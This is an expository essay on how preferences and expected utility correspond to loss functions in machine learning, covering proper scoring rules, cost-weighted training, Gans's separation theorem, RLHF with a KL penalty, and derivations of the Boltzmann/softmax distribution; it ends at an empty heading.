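# Preferences over outcomes and loss functions in machine learning: how they correspond, and the role of the softmax and Boltzmann distributions

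## Preference, utility, loss and training

Decision theory and machine learning both describe a system in terms of a number to be maximised or minimised. In decision theory the number is expected utility. An agent ranks the possible outcomes, and if the ranking is orderly enough, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the average of a numerical score. In machine learning the number is a loss. A program makes predictions, a formula scores each one against data, and a training procedure adjusts the program to lower the average score. An exponential formula, called the Boltzmann distribution in physics and softmax in machine learning, converts utilities into probabilities and back, so one description can often be translated into the other. The translation holds only under certain conditions, which are easy to overlook.

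A spam filter can err by letting spam through or by deleting a real letter. Suppose the programmer counts one point for either mistake and picks the version with the fewest points. Out of 1,000 messages, version A lets through 10 pieces of spam and deletes 5 letters, while version B lets through 30 pieces of spam and deletes no letters. A has 15 points and B has 30, so the programmer ships A. But suppose the person receiving the mail considers one lost letter as bad as 20 pieces of spam. With that weighting, A has 110 points and B has 30, so this person would prefer B. Counting both mistakes equally fits the preferences of someone who minds a lost letter no more than an unwanted advertisement, and there may be nobody involved who feels that way.

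### Preference and expected utility

Here, a preference is a ranking that an agent's choices follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that most philosophers mean something more, a judgement that explains the choices, while many economists mean only the choices themselves. The mathematics is the same under either definition.

Representing preferences with numbers starts from two conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent that violates Transitivity by ranking B above A, C above B and A above C will pay a little for each trade from A to B to C and back to A, ending with the option it started with and less money. If the list of options is finite, these two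 conditions guarantee that some assignment of numbers reproduces the ranking. But the numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages are not meaningful. The encyclopedia gives the example of two pairs of options, one with scores of 2 and 4 and the other with scores of 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, but changing the 5 to a 10 gives the second pair the higher average without changing the order of the four options.

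Decision theorists use lotteries to assign outcomes utilities that can be meaningfully averaged. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes are in preference. For the mailbox owner, each message has three possible outcomes: the filter handles it correctly, spam reaches the inbox, or a letter is lost. Correct handling is the best outcome and has utility 1, while losing a letter is the worst and has utility 0. The owner then identifies the gamble between these two that would be exactly as good as one certain piece of spam in the inbox. If that gamble has a 1 in 20 chance of losing a letter, spam in the inbox has utility 0.95.

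Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in its modern form, states when this method works for every lottery at once. Besides Completeness and Transitivity it needs two more axioms:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place.

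A preference over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. Some readers hesitate to accept Continuity because it implies that a person would accept some small chance of death for ten dollars. The encyclopedia answers that people do accept such a chance whenever they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

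The utility function is unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Since probabilities sum to one, the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the lotteries stay in the same order when a is positive. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order and yields a loss. The table applies both kinds of rescaling to the mailbox example, treating each version of the filter as a lottery over what happens to one message.

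| | Utility u | 4u + 1 | Loss, 20 − 20u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message handled correctly | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Spam in the inbox | 0.95 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Letter lost | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Version A, expected value | 0.9945 | 4.978 | 0.11 |
| Version B, expected value | 0.9985 | 4.994 | 0.03 |

Version B wins in every column. (The scale does matter once utilities are exponentiated.) The table also counts five lost letters as five times as bad as one. Anyone who adds up errors makes this assumption about the person, and it does not follow from the four axioms.

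In the table, the step from a lost letter to spam is nineteen times the step from spam to a correct result. Most theorists would not infer from this that the owner cares nineteen times as intensely about the larger step. Mongin (1997) explains in *Expected Utility Theory* that they rejected this kind of inference after long argument in the 1950s, because the utilities come from attitudes to gambles, and a separate measure of intensity, if one exists, need not agree with them. The economist John Harsanyi was a prominent dissenter. Two people's utilities also can't be compared on one scale without an extra assumption, which matters to anyone who writes a single loss for a million mailboxes.

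### Why Independence makes expected utility an average

Independence does most of the work in the theorem. Take any lottery over the three mailbox outcomes. By Continuity, each outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. By Independence, swapping an outcome inside a lottery for something equally good leaves the lottery's rank unchanged. So swap them all. What remains is a gamble on gambles, and if only the final chances matter to the agent (a condition that some presentations list as an axiom of its own), it reduces to a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Its chance of the best is

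p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃,

where the p's are the original probabilities and the u's the utilities. A larger chance of the best is better, so this sum ranks the lotteries. Each probability enters it multiplied by a fixed number and nothing else, which is what "linear in probabilities" means. Moving one percentage point of probability from "spam in the inbox" to "letter lost" does the same harm whether the chance of a lost letter was 0 or 50 per cent beforehand.

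People often make choices that are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. The French economist Maurice Allais asked his subjects to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most took the certain sum. He then offered an 11 per cent chance of 100 million or a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, and most took the chance of 500 million. No utility function fits both choices. After subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides, the first choice requires 0.11·u(100) to be greater than 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0), while the second requires it to be less.

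Mongin notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated Independence explicitly, and that others identified it as an axiom when they rebuilt the proof in the early 1950s. He thinks decision theorists were right to give up Independence and keep the other axioms when describing human behaviour. Many still defend it as a standard for what a rational agent should do. Independence bears directly on machine learning, because anyone who ranks options by an average has already accepted the linear form.

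### Loss as negative utility

The theorem takes probabilities as given, but a spam filter isn't given the probability that a message is spam. The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory for this situation. O'Reilly's *Decision functions*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea of assigning losses to errors back to Bernoulli, Laplace and Gauss, and *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) credits the loss function to William Gosset, the brewery statistician who published as "Student". Wald generalized the idea. His framework has a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world (one of which is true), a loss for each pairing of action and state, and an observation whose result depends on the true state. A decision function assigns an action to every possible observation, and its expected loss is called its risk.

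In his 1939 paper Wald called the loss a "weight function", since it weighs some errors more heavily than others. According to Giocoli, he stressed that choosing its shape is not a mathematical or statistical matter. This largely answers the question about the spam filter, because the weights have to come from what is at stake for somebody and cannot be found in the mail, however much of it there is. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, also discusses weight functions that are 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, and defends them as simplifications of theoretical interest. The programmer's points are such a function, put to practical use.

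Gutmann (2025), in *Decision making under uncertainty*, uses a medical example to show how losses and probabilities together determine a decision. A 70-year-old man who may have mild cognitive impairment can either do nothing or take up exercise and memory training. The losses, in years of healthy life, are: 0.038 if he has the condition and does nothing, about 0.03 if he has it and acts, 0.002 if he acts without having it, and 0 if he is healthy and does nothing. Before any test, the chance of impairment is 1 in 9, and doing nothing has the lower expected loss, about 0.004 against 0.005. An online test raises the chance to 2 in 3 but leaves the four losses unchanged, and acting then has the lower expected loss, 0.021 against 0.025.

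Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, describes a loss as the negative of a utility, as is usual. Statisticians normally also require the loss to be zero for a correct decision and never negative, which a utility with its sign flipped need not satisfy. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald in 1951, met these requirements by defining the loss of an action in a state as the most the agent could have earned in that state minus what the action earns. This uses a different baseline in each state, whereas the theorem allows only a single constant. If the action has no influence on which state is true, the average baseline is the same for every action, so the change doesn't affect how actions rank on average. But it can change which action is chosen under minimax, the rule Wald often recommended when there are no probabilities over the states. Minimax selects the action whose worst possible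 loss is smallest.

### Log loss, entropy and divergence

Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of Wald's day, held that scientific inference should not take into account the consequences of faulty judgements. The most common loss in machine learning partly fits his view, because it scores a stated probability without reference to how anyone will use it. A predictor states a distribution q over the possible results, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that q gave to the result that happens. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

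Four quantities follow from this, and we can compute each for a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time. Logarithms here are natural.

The log probability of heads is log 0.75 = −0.288, and of tails log 0.25 = −1.386. Entropy is the average negative log probability, with each result weighted by its probability, so this coin's entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

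Cross-entropy is the average of minus log q(x), where q is the predictor's distribution and x is drawn from p, the coin's true distribution. A predictor who believes the coin is fair has a loss of 0.693 on either result, so the cross-entropy is 0.693. The KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p, here 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131. It is the part of the loss that comes from being wrong about the coin; the other 0.562 remains even for a predictor who knows p exactly. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. If the coin is fair and the predictor expects three heads out of four, it is 0.144.

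The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, and the entropy of p does not depend on q. Gutmann concludes that the expected log loss is smallest exactly when the predictor reports the true distribution, which makes log loss useful. Losses with this property are called proper.

### Average loss and gradient descent

A neural network computes its predictions from the input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. With the weights fixed, the network gives every message some probability of being spam. The programmer has a data set of messages with correct labels, takes the loss on each, and averages:

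average loss(w) = (1/n) × [loss on message 1 + … + loss on message n],

where w stands for all the weights together. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, since it estimates Wald's risk from data. The estimate can flatter. A network with enough weights can come close to memorising its training mail and still do badly on next week's.

Training is the search for weights that make the average small, and the standard method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

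new w = w − η × (slope of the average loss at w),

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Then it does the same again, thousands or millions of times, usually estimating the slope from a small random batch of the data.

The coin can be treated as a network with a single weight, q, the probability of heads. Suppose the data are three heads and a tail, and training starts at q = 0.5, where the average loss is 0.693 and the slope is −1. With η = 0.05, the first step takes q to 0.55 and the loss to 0.648. The slope there is −0.81, so the next step is shorter, taking q to 0.59 and the loss to 0.618. The steps keep shrinking as q approaches 0.75, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.562, the entropy of the data. Gradient descent finds the minimum here because there is only one weight and one minimum. In a large network it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss, and where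 training ends depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and when the programmer stops it.

Averaging is a choice here too. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) points out that the expected loss is the average of a loss that varies randomly from case to case. Two settings of the weights can have the same average loss, and so count as equally good, even when one errs slightly on every message and the other errs disastrously on a few.

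### Outcomes, predictions and weight settings

Preferences, losses and average losses rank different things. A preference ranks outcomes and lotteries over them. For example, the owner of the mailbox would rather see spam than lose a letter. A loss ranks predictions about a message once it is known whether the message was spam. If it was, 0.9 was a better prediction than 0.6. The average loss ranks settings of the weights, each of which defines a whole candidate filter. The training procedure, which operates from outside the filter, uses this last ranking.

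Deriving one of these rankings from another requires something extra each time, and changing it can reverse the result. Suppose ten messages arrive, five spam and five letters. Under weight setting C, the filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine of them but only 0.4 on one letter, so it rates that letter 60 per cent likely to be spam. Under setting D, it gives the correct label 0.8 every time. The average log loss is 0.10 for C and 0.22 for D, so training favours C. If the mail program deletes whatever the filter rates above 50 per cent likely to be spam, C loses a letter, which lowers the owner's utility by 20, while D makes no mistakes, so the owner prefers D. If the program deletes only what the filter rates above 95 per cent, C makes no mistakes while D lets all five pieces of spam through, which lowers the owner's utility by 5, so the owner prefers C. The weights,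 predictions and losses are the same in both cases, so the owner's preference between C and D depends on the mail program's deletion rule, which is not part of the training loss.

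## Turning a decision problem into a loss function

One way to bring the mail program's deletion rule into the loss is to work out what the user of a forecast will do with it, and score the forecast by the consequences of that action. *Forecasting and Decision Theory* (Granger and Machina, 2006) examines how the features of a decision problem combine into a loss function for judging forecasts. The loss is the utility the user gives up by acting on the forecast instead of on perfect information.

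### From costs to a loss

Suppose a clinic uses a computer to read chest X-rays and must decide which patients to call back. Calling back a healthy patient costs 1, failing to call back a patient with pneumonia costs 9, and a correct decision costs nothing. If a patient has pneumonia with probability q, calling back has an expected cost of 1 − q and not calling has an expected cost of 9q. The two are equal at q = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the clinic should call back everyone at or above 0.1. In general,

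threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

For the mailbox owner, deleting a real letter is a false alarm and leaving spam in the inbox is a miss, so the threshold for deleting a message is a spam probability of 20/21, or about 0.95.

If the clinic acts on a forecast p, the loss for a patient with pneumonia is 0 when p is at least 0.1 and 9 when it is lower. For a healthy patient, the loss is 1 when p is at least 0.1 and 0 when it is lower. If a patient's true probability of pneumonia is 0.3, every forecast of at least 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.7, and every lower forecast has an expected loss of 2.7. Forecasting the true probability therefore minimizes the expected loss, but so does forecasting 0.12 or 0.95.

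This construction works for any decision problem. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) starts from a set of outcomes, a set of actions and a loss, and derives a proper scoring rule, an entropy and a divergence. The clinic's entropy is the expected loss of its best action, which is the smaller of 9q and 1 − q. It peaks at 0.9 when q = 0.1, where both actions have the same expected loss. The divergence is the extra expected loss from acting on p when the true probability is q. It is zero if p and q lie on the same side of 0.1, and |10q − 1| otherwise. Applied to log loss, the same construction gives Shannon entropy and the KL divergence.

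The clinic's loss is poorly suited to training, though. It is flat except for a jump at 0.1, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. It is also specific to one clinic. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that matching the loss used to fit a model to the loss used to judge it is impractical, because people use the same forecast for many purposes. They also saw little evidence that matching the two would change how forecasts compare.

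### Losses that reward honest probabilities

We can also start from a loss and ask what a forecaster would report to minimise it. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a loss strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The clinic's loss is proper but not strictly proper.

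According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of the proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage used such rules as a foundation for subjective probability in 1971. Just as choices between lotteries can reveal a person's utilities, a report of 0.3 under a strictly proper loss reveals a probability of 0.3. This requires the loss to be in units of utility. If the loss is in money, someone who dislikes financial risk may report a probability different from their own.

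Log loss is strictly proper, and for two outcomes the proof is short. If the event has probability q, with q between 0 and 1, the expected loss from reporting p is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and its slope is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive, so the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at p = q. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that every proper loss has its own counterpart to the KL divergence, called a Bregman divergence, and that every Bregman divergence comes from a proper loss.

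Some natural-looking losses are not proper. One is the absolute error, the distance between p and the result (1 or 0). When q = 0.3, its expected value is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0. A forecaster who believes there is a 30 per cent chance of rain therefore minimises the expected loss by reporting a zero per cent chance.

Honest reports reveal what a forecaster believes but not what anyone stands to gain or lose. A forecaster minimising either log loss or squared error will report q, so the reports don't show which loss was used. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, studied when an observer can work out a forecaster's loss function from the forecasts, the results and the information the forecaster had. They found that essentially different losses can produce the same forecasts in all situations. Such cases are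 exceptional among continuous losses, but recovering the loss still depends on how much the probabilities vary from one forecast to the next.

### Putting the costs into the log loss

The clinic might want a smooth loss that also reflects its costs. The usual approach is to multiply the log loss by 9 whenever the patient has pneumonia. The expected loss becomes

−9q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and setting its slope to zero gives

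p = 9q / (9q + 1 − q).

The best report now has nine times the true odds. A true probability of 0.05 becomes a report of 0.32, 0.1 becomes 0.5, and 0.3 becomes 0.79. A clinic that trains with these weights and calls back everyone with a report of 0.5 or above makes the same decisions as one that trains with ordinary log loss and uses a threshold of 0.1.

It should not both weight the loss and lower the threshold. Applying a threshold of 0.1 to the weighted reports would count the costs twice, and patients with a chance of pneumonia as low as 1 in 82 would be called back.

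Dividing the reported odds by 9 recovers q, so no information has been lost so far. But this assumes that the network has already learned q. It first has to learn to tell one X-ray from another, and the loss also determines the gradients used in that training.

### What weighted training did to chest X-rays

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods experimentally in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained deep networks to diagnose chest X-rays and transformers to label small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. In most comparisons, they made one class count 99 times as much as any other. They trained one set of networks on the weighted log loss. They trained the other set on ordinary log loss, then adjusted its predictions with the multi-class version of the formula above. They ran each method five times and scored both on the weighted loss, which only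 the first set had trained on. They also scored final classifications with a weighted count of correct answers, here called utility.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
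| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons. In six, the worst of its five runs beat the best run of weighted training. The gains in utility were smaller, and two comparisons showed no difference to three decimal places. This is expected, because a better probability improves a classification only if it changes which class ranks highest.

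Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a classifier's two tasks, learning and choosing, and arguing that the weights give the right incentive only for choosing. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report is 0.92 for a patient whose probability of pneumonia is 0.1 and 0.99 for a patient whose probability is 0.5. Learning to tell these two patients apart barely changes the report, so it barely lowers the loss.

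Noise is another, more ordinary explanation. Pneumonia made up 0.3 per cent of the training data, and a weight of 99 gives those few images about 23 per cent of the total weight, so their accidental features have a large influence. The paper considers a related argument from classical statistics, but objects that it would predict good results for unweighted training even without the adjustment. The unadjusted predictions did worse than weighted training. I don't think that rules out noise, because unadjusted predictions would score badly on the weighted loss even if every probability were correct.

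The study is also limited evidence of how large the difference is, because it used one extreme ratio for most comparisons and reported each method's results from the point in training where it did best on the test data. Charles Elkan had conjectured earlier, in 2001, that putting costs into training would make little difference compared with putting them into the decision.

### Gans's separation theorem

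Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when training without the costs is better for every possible user, whatever their costs. His model leaves out gradient descent and treats training as a choice of how far to spread the learned probabilities. A network that learns nothing gives every patient the base rate. A better one gives some patients higher probabilities and others lower ones, with the same average. Training minimises

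average of H(Q) + C(Q),

where Q is the learned probability, H(q) is the lowest expected loss available at probability q, and C is the cost of learning. C stands for limited data, limited network size and regularisation (penalties that engineers add to discourage complicated solutions).

The central assumption, called diminishing value of information, is that putting preferences into the loss reduces the benefit of spreading the probabilities further. Mathematically, H for the weighted loss minus H for the unweighted loss must be convex (curve upwards).

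By the first theorem, weighted training then moves the learned probabilities towards the base rate. Let Q₀ be the result of unweighted training and Q₁ the result of weighted training. Each is the best choice under its own loss, which gives two inequalities. Adding them cancels the learning costs and shows that moving from Q₁ to Q₀ lowers the unweighted loss by at least as much as the weighted loss. If Q₁ were more spread out than Q₀, the assumption would imply the opposite. The proof also requires one of them to be a more spread-out version of the other, which Gans acknowledges is a substantive restriction.

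The separation theorem holds because a user's lowest expected cost is a concave function of the probability. For the clinic, this cost is the smaller of 9q and 1 − q, and the minimum of two straight lines is concave. Spreading the probabilities out while keeping their average the same therefore never raises the average cost. The same is true for any list of actions and any costs, so every user who chooses the best action for each probability does at least as well with Q₀.

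Suppose 8 per cent of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, and unweighted training sorts patients into two equal groups with pneumonia probabilities of 0.02 and 0.14. The clinic calls back the second group, and its average cost is 0.52 per patient. If weighted training produces groups at 0.05 and 0.11 instead, the cost rises to 0.67. If the two probabilities are even closer and both are below 0.1, the clinic calls nobody back and the cost is 0.72, the same as with no X-rays. In either case, changing the threshold can't bring the cost back down to 0.52, because the groups no longer separate sick patients from healthy ones as well.

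The scale of the weights affects whether the central assumption holds. Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the best report unchanged but makes the loss larger relative to the resources needed for learning. The table shows the benefit of a small gain in information under weighted training, as a multiple of the benefit under ordinary log loss. All three columns reflect the clinic's 9-to-1 preference.

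| True probability | Weights 1 and 1/9 | Weights 1.8 and 0.2 | Weights 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 8.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.10 |

The assumption requires every multiple to be at most 1, and Gans proves that this happens only when neither weight exceeds 1. With weights of 9 and 1, the inequality is reversed, and weighted training would spread the probabilities further. Autor and colleagues scaled their weights so that a network reporting only the base rates would have the same loss under both methods. This scaling always leaves at least one weight above 1, so the theorem, which covers two outcomes, would not apply even to a two-class version of their experiment. Weighted training may still have pulled the probabilities inwards, but their results don't confirm the theorem.

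The best argument for weighting is that the multiple is highest at low probabilities in every column. The clinic's decisions depend on distinguishing between probabilities near 0.1, and a small network might benefit from concentrating its capacity there. Gans accepts that putting preferences into the loss can help with a specific objective when his assumptions fail.

### When users cannot apply the right threshold

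The separation theorem assumes that users act correctly on probabilities. Suppose the clinic's staff call patients back only when the reported probability is 0.5 or above, whatever the costs. Given unweighted probabilities of 0.02 and 0.14, they call nobody, at a cost of 0.72. Given the weighted probabilities, 0.16 and 0.59, they call the right group, at a cost of 0.52. The clinic could produce the weighted probabilities through weighted training, or by training on ordinary log loss and multiplying the odds by 9 afterwards.

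The formal reversal in Gans depends on the effort it takes to use a forecast. He cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists were told that an AI system's probabilities were well calibrated, but still overrode many confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. In his model, a user either ignores the tool or spends attention in proportion to the information it provides, measured by how much it lowers the average entropy. Weighted training is better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses.

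For the clinic, the forecast with groups at 0.02 and 0.14 carries 0.027 units of information, and the one with groups at 0.05 and 0.11 carries 0.006. If attention costs less than about 7.1 per unit, the more informative forecast is better. Between 7.1 and 8.0 the less informative one is better, and above 8.0 the staff should ignore both. This holds only if users can't simplify the forecast themselves. A designer who trains without weights and then displays a few risk bands, or a plain recommendation, can often save the same attention without discarding what the network learned.

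### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Gans asks the same question about language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to assign numerical rewards that predict their choices, and further training raises the expected reward of the language model's outputs. A penalty equal to the KL coefficient times the KL divergence from the original model keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. The optimal probability of each output is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / KL coefficient), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

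If the reward equals the true probability that an output is acceptable, and the objective stays fixed, RLHF never makes the average result worse. If the objective can change after training, a small KL coefficient becomes a disadvantage, because the model concentrates on outputs that suit the old objective. Gans proves that a system which waits to learn the objective and then picks the best output does strictly better, and calls the difference a capability tax. The comparison favors that system by assuming it can search every possible output without using time or computing power. In practice, generating many candidates takes both, and RLHF does that work in advance.

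A third result concerns a reward that is partly wrong. In his example a model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability starts at 0.743. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, it rises to 0.82, mostly because probability moves from output 2 to output 1. With a coefficient of 0.005, it falls to 0.55. As the coefficient approaches zero, average acceptability approaches 0.4, because the probability concentrates on output 3, which has the highest reward.

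These results don't follow from the separation theorem, because the theorem compares predictors with the same average, while RLHF is designed to change the average quality of the outputs. The theorem applies more directly to the classifiers around a language model, such as one that estimates whether an answer is safe to show. A developer can train such a classifier to estimate probabilities accurately, then adjust the threshold for showing an answer when the policy changes.

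### What a preference-free loss leaves open

Gans calls strictly proper losses "preference-free", but there are many of them, and each favours some decisions over others. Consider a family of users like the clinic, one for each threshold c between 0 and 1, with a false-alarm cost of c and a miss cost of 1 − c. Give each user a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) and add up their losses. If the patient has pneumonia, a forecast of p causes a miss for every user whose threshold is above p, so the total is

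∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) · 1/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from p to 1 of dc/c = −log p,

which is the log loss. The same calculation for a healthy patient gives −log(1 − p). Squared error comes from giving every user the same weight. Autor and colleagues trace decompositions of this kind to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, Savage in 1971 and Schervish in 1989. Log loss gives a user with a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a user with a threshold of 0.5, so it suits people who face very unequal costs.

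The choice of loss would not matter if all the forecasters used correct models free of estimation error and each one's information contained the next one's. Every suitable loss would then rank them in the same order, as Patton (2019) notes in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*. Real networks do not meet these conditions. In the earlier example of weight settings C and D, if C gave its one bad letter a probability of 0.3 of being a letter, instead of 0.4, C would still have the lower log loss, 0.13 against 0.22, but D would now have the lower squared error, 0.040 against 0.049.

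Gans finds that, under his model's assumptions, log loss leads to more informative predictions than squared error and so serves every user at least as well. This ranking also depends on how the losses are scaled. If squared error is multiplied by 5, it rewards information more than log loss does at middling probabilities and less near 0 and 1, so neither loss is better for every user.

The designer also chooses which outcomes get their own probability. If the training labels record only "pneumonia", the network outputs a single probability for bacterial and viral cases together. A clinic that would treat the two differently can't distinguish them by changing its threshold.

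## The Boltzmann distribution and the softmax function

Gans's formula for a language model after RLHF multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward / KL coefficient). Ludwig Boltzmann used the same kind of exponential in 1868 to describe gases, and physicists explain it by counting the ways a large body can hold energy. Two other arguments lead to it without physics, and only these carry over to classifiers and agents.

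### A small system in a heat bath

In *Canonical Probability Distribution*, Fitzpatrick (2016) considers one molecule in the air of a classroom. The molecule gains and loses energy as it collides with its neighbours, but there is so much air that its temperature stays the same. Physicists call the air a heat bath. The problem is to find the probability of each state of the molecule, where a state is a complete description of it at one moment.

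If the molecule and the air exchange energy with nothing else, their total energy is constant. The basic assumption is that every complete arrangement of the two with that total energy is equally probable. The probability of one state of the molecule is therefore proportional to the number of arrangements of the air compatible with it. When the molecule has more energy, the air has less energy and therefore fewer possible arrangements.

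We can count the arrangements in a miniature version. Suppose 101 atoms share 100 indivisible units of energy, and each atom can hold any number of them. One atom is the small system and the other 100 are the bath. If the one atom holds nothing, the bath has about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ ways to distribute the 100 units. If it holds one unit, the bath has 0.503 times as many ways to distribute the remaining 99. A second unit multiplies the number of ways by another 0.500, and a third by 0.497. The atom therefore holds zero, one, two or three units with probabilities 0.500, 0.251, 0.126 and 0.062. Each extra unit roughly halves the probability, so the decline is nearly exponential.

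The factor barely changes because the bath is large. With three atoms in the bath and three units to share, the factors would be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.33, so the decline would not be exponential.

For a large bath in general, let N be the number of arrangements available to the bath, which depends on the bath's energy. If the small system has energy E, then

log N(total − E) ≈ log N(total) − βE,

where β is the slope of log N. Fitzpatrick applies the straight-line approximation to log N because N itself changes too quickly for it to work. Exponentiating gives the Boltzmann distribution:

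P(state) = exp(−βE) / Z.

Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−βE) over all the system's states. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the miniature version, β is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the atoms shared 1,000 units instead of 100, the first factor would be 0.91 and β about 0.09. More energy per atom means a higher temperature, so β falls as temperature rises. The exact relation is β = 1/(kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts degrees into units of energy. *Derivation of Canonical Ensemble* (Styer, 2017) gets the same result from the ratio of two states' probabilities, in which every property of the bath except its temperature cancels out.

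Fitzpatrick notes that the result often confuses people who have learned that all states are equally probable. That assumption applies to the molecule and the air together, while the Boltzmann distribution applies to the molecule alone.

### Maximum entropy at a fixed average energy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) that the formula doesn't depend on a heat bath. He treated statistical mechanics as a form of inference from incomplete information. His rule was to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what is known. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal" about everything else.

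Suppose a system has three states with energies 0, 1 and 2, and we know only that its average energy is 0.425. Many distributions have this average, including some that give a state zero probability even though nothing we know excludes it. One of these has probabilities 0.7875, 0 and 0.2125 and an entropy of 0.517. Another has probabilities 0.575, 0.425 and 0 and an entropy of 0.682.

*The maximum entropy framework*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Warwick, solves problems of this kind with Lagrange multipliers. The method adds each constraint to the quantity being maximised, multiplied by an unknown number. Here there are two constraints, the average energy and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, so the function to maximise is

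−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − β(Σ pᵢEᵢ − 0.425) − μ(Σ pᵢ − 1).

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 − βEᵢ − μ = 0, so pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ) / Z,

where Z = exp(1 + μ). This is the Boltzmann distribution again. The value of β that gives an average energy of 0.425 is 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with an entropy of 0.832.

The multiplier β is the rate at which the highest possible entropy rises with the average energy. At β = 1, raising the average by 0.01 raises this maximum by about 0.01. This matches its meaning for the heat bath, where β was the slope of log N. But β need not be positive here. If the average energy is 1, all three states are equally probable and β is 0. If the average is above 1, β is negative and the state with the most energy is the most probable.

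The heat bath derivation predicts how often a molecule will be in each state, while Jaynes's derivation concerns what someone with limited information should believe. Critics objected that such beliefs need not match any observed frequency. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, replies that the maximum entropy principle is most useful when the beliefs and frequencies disagree, because the disagreement shows that something besides the average energy affects the system.

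### The variational principle

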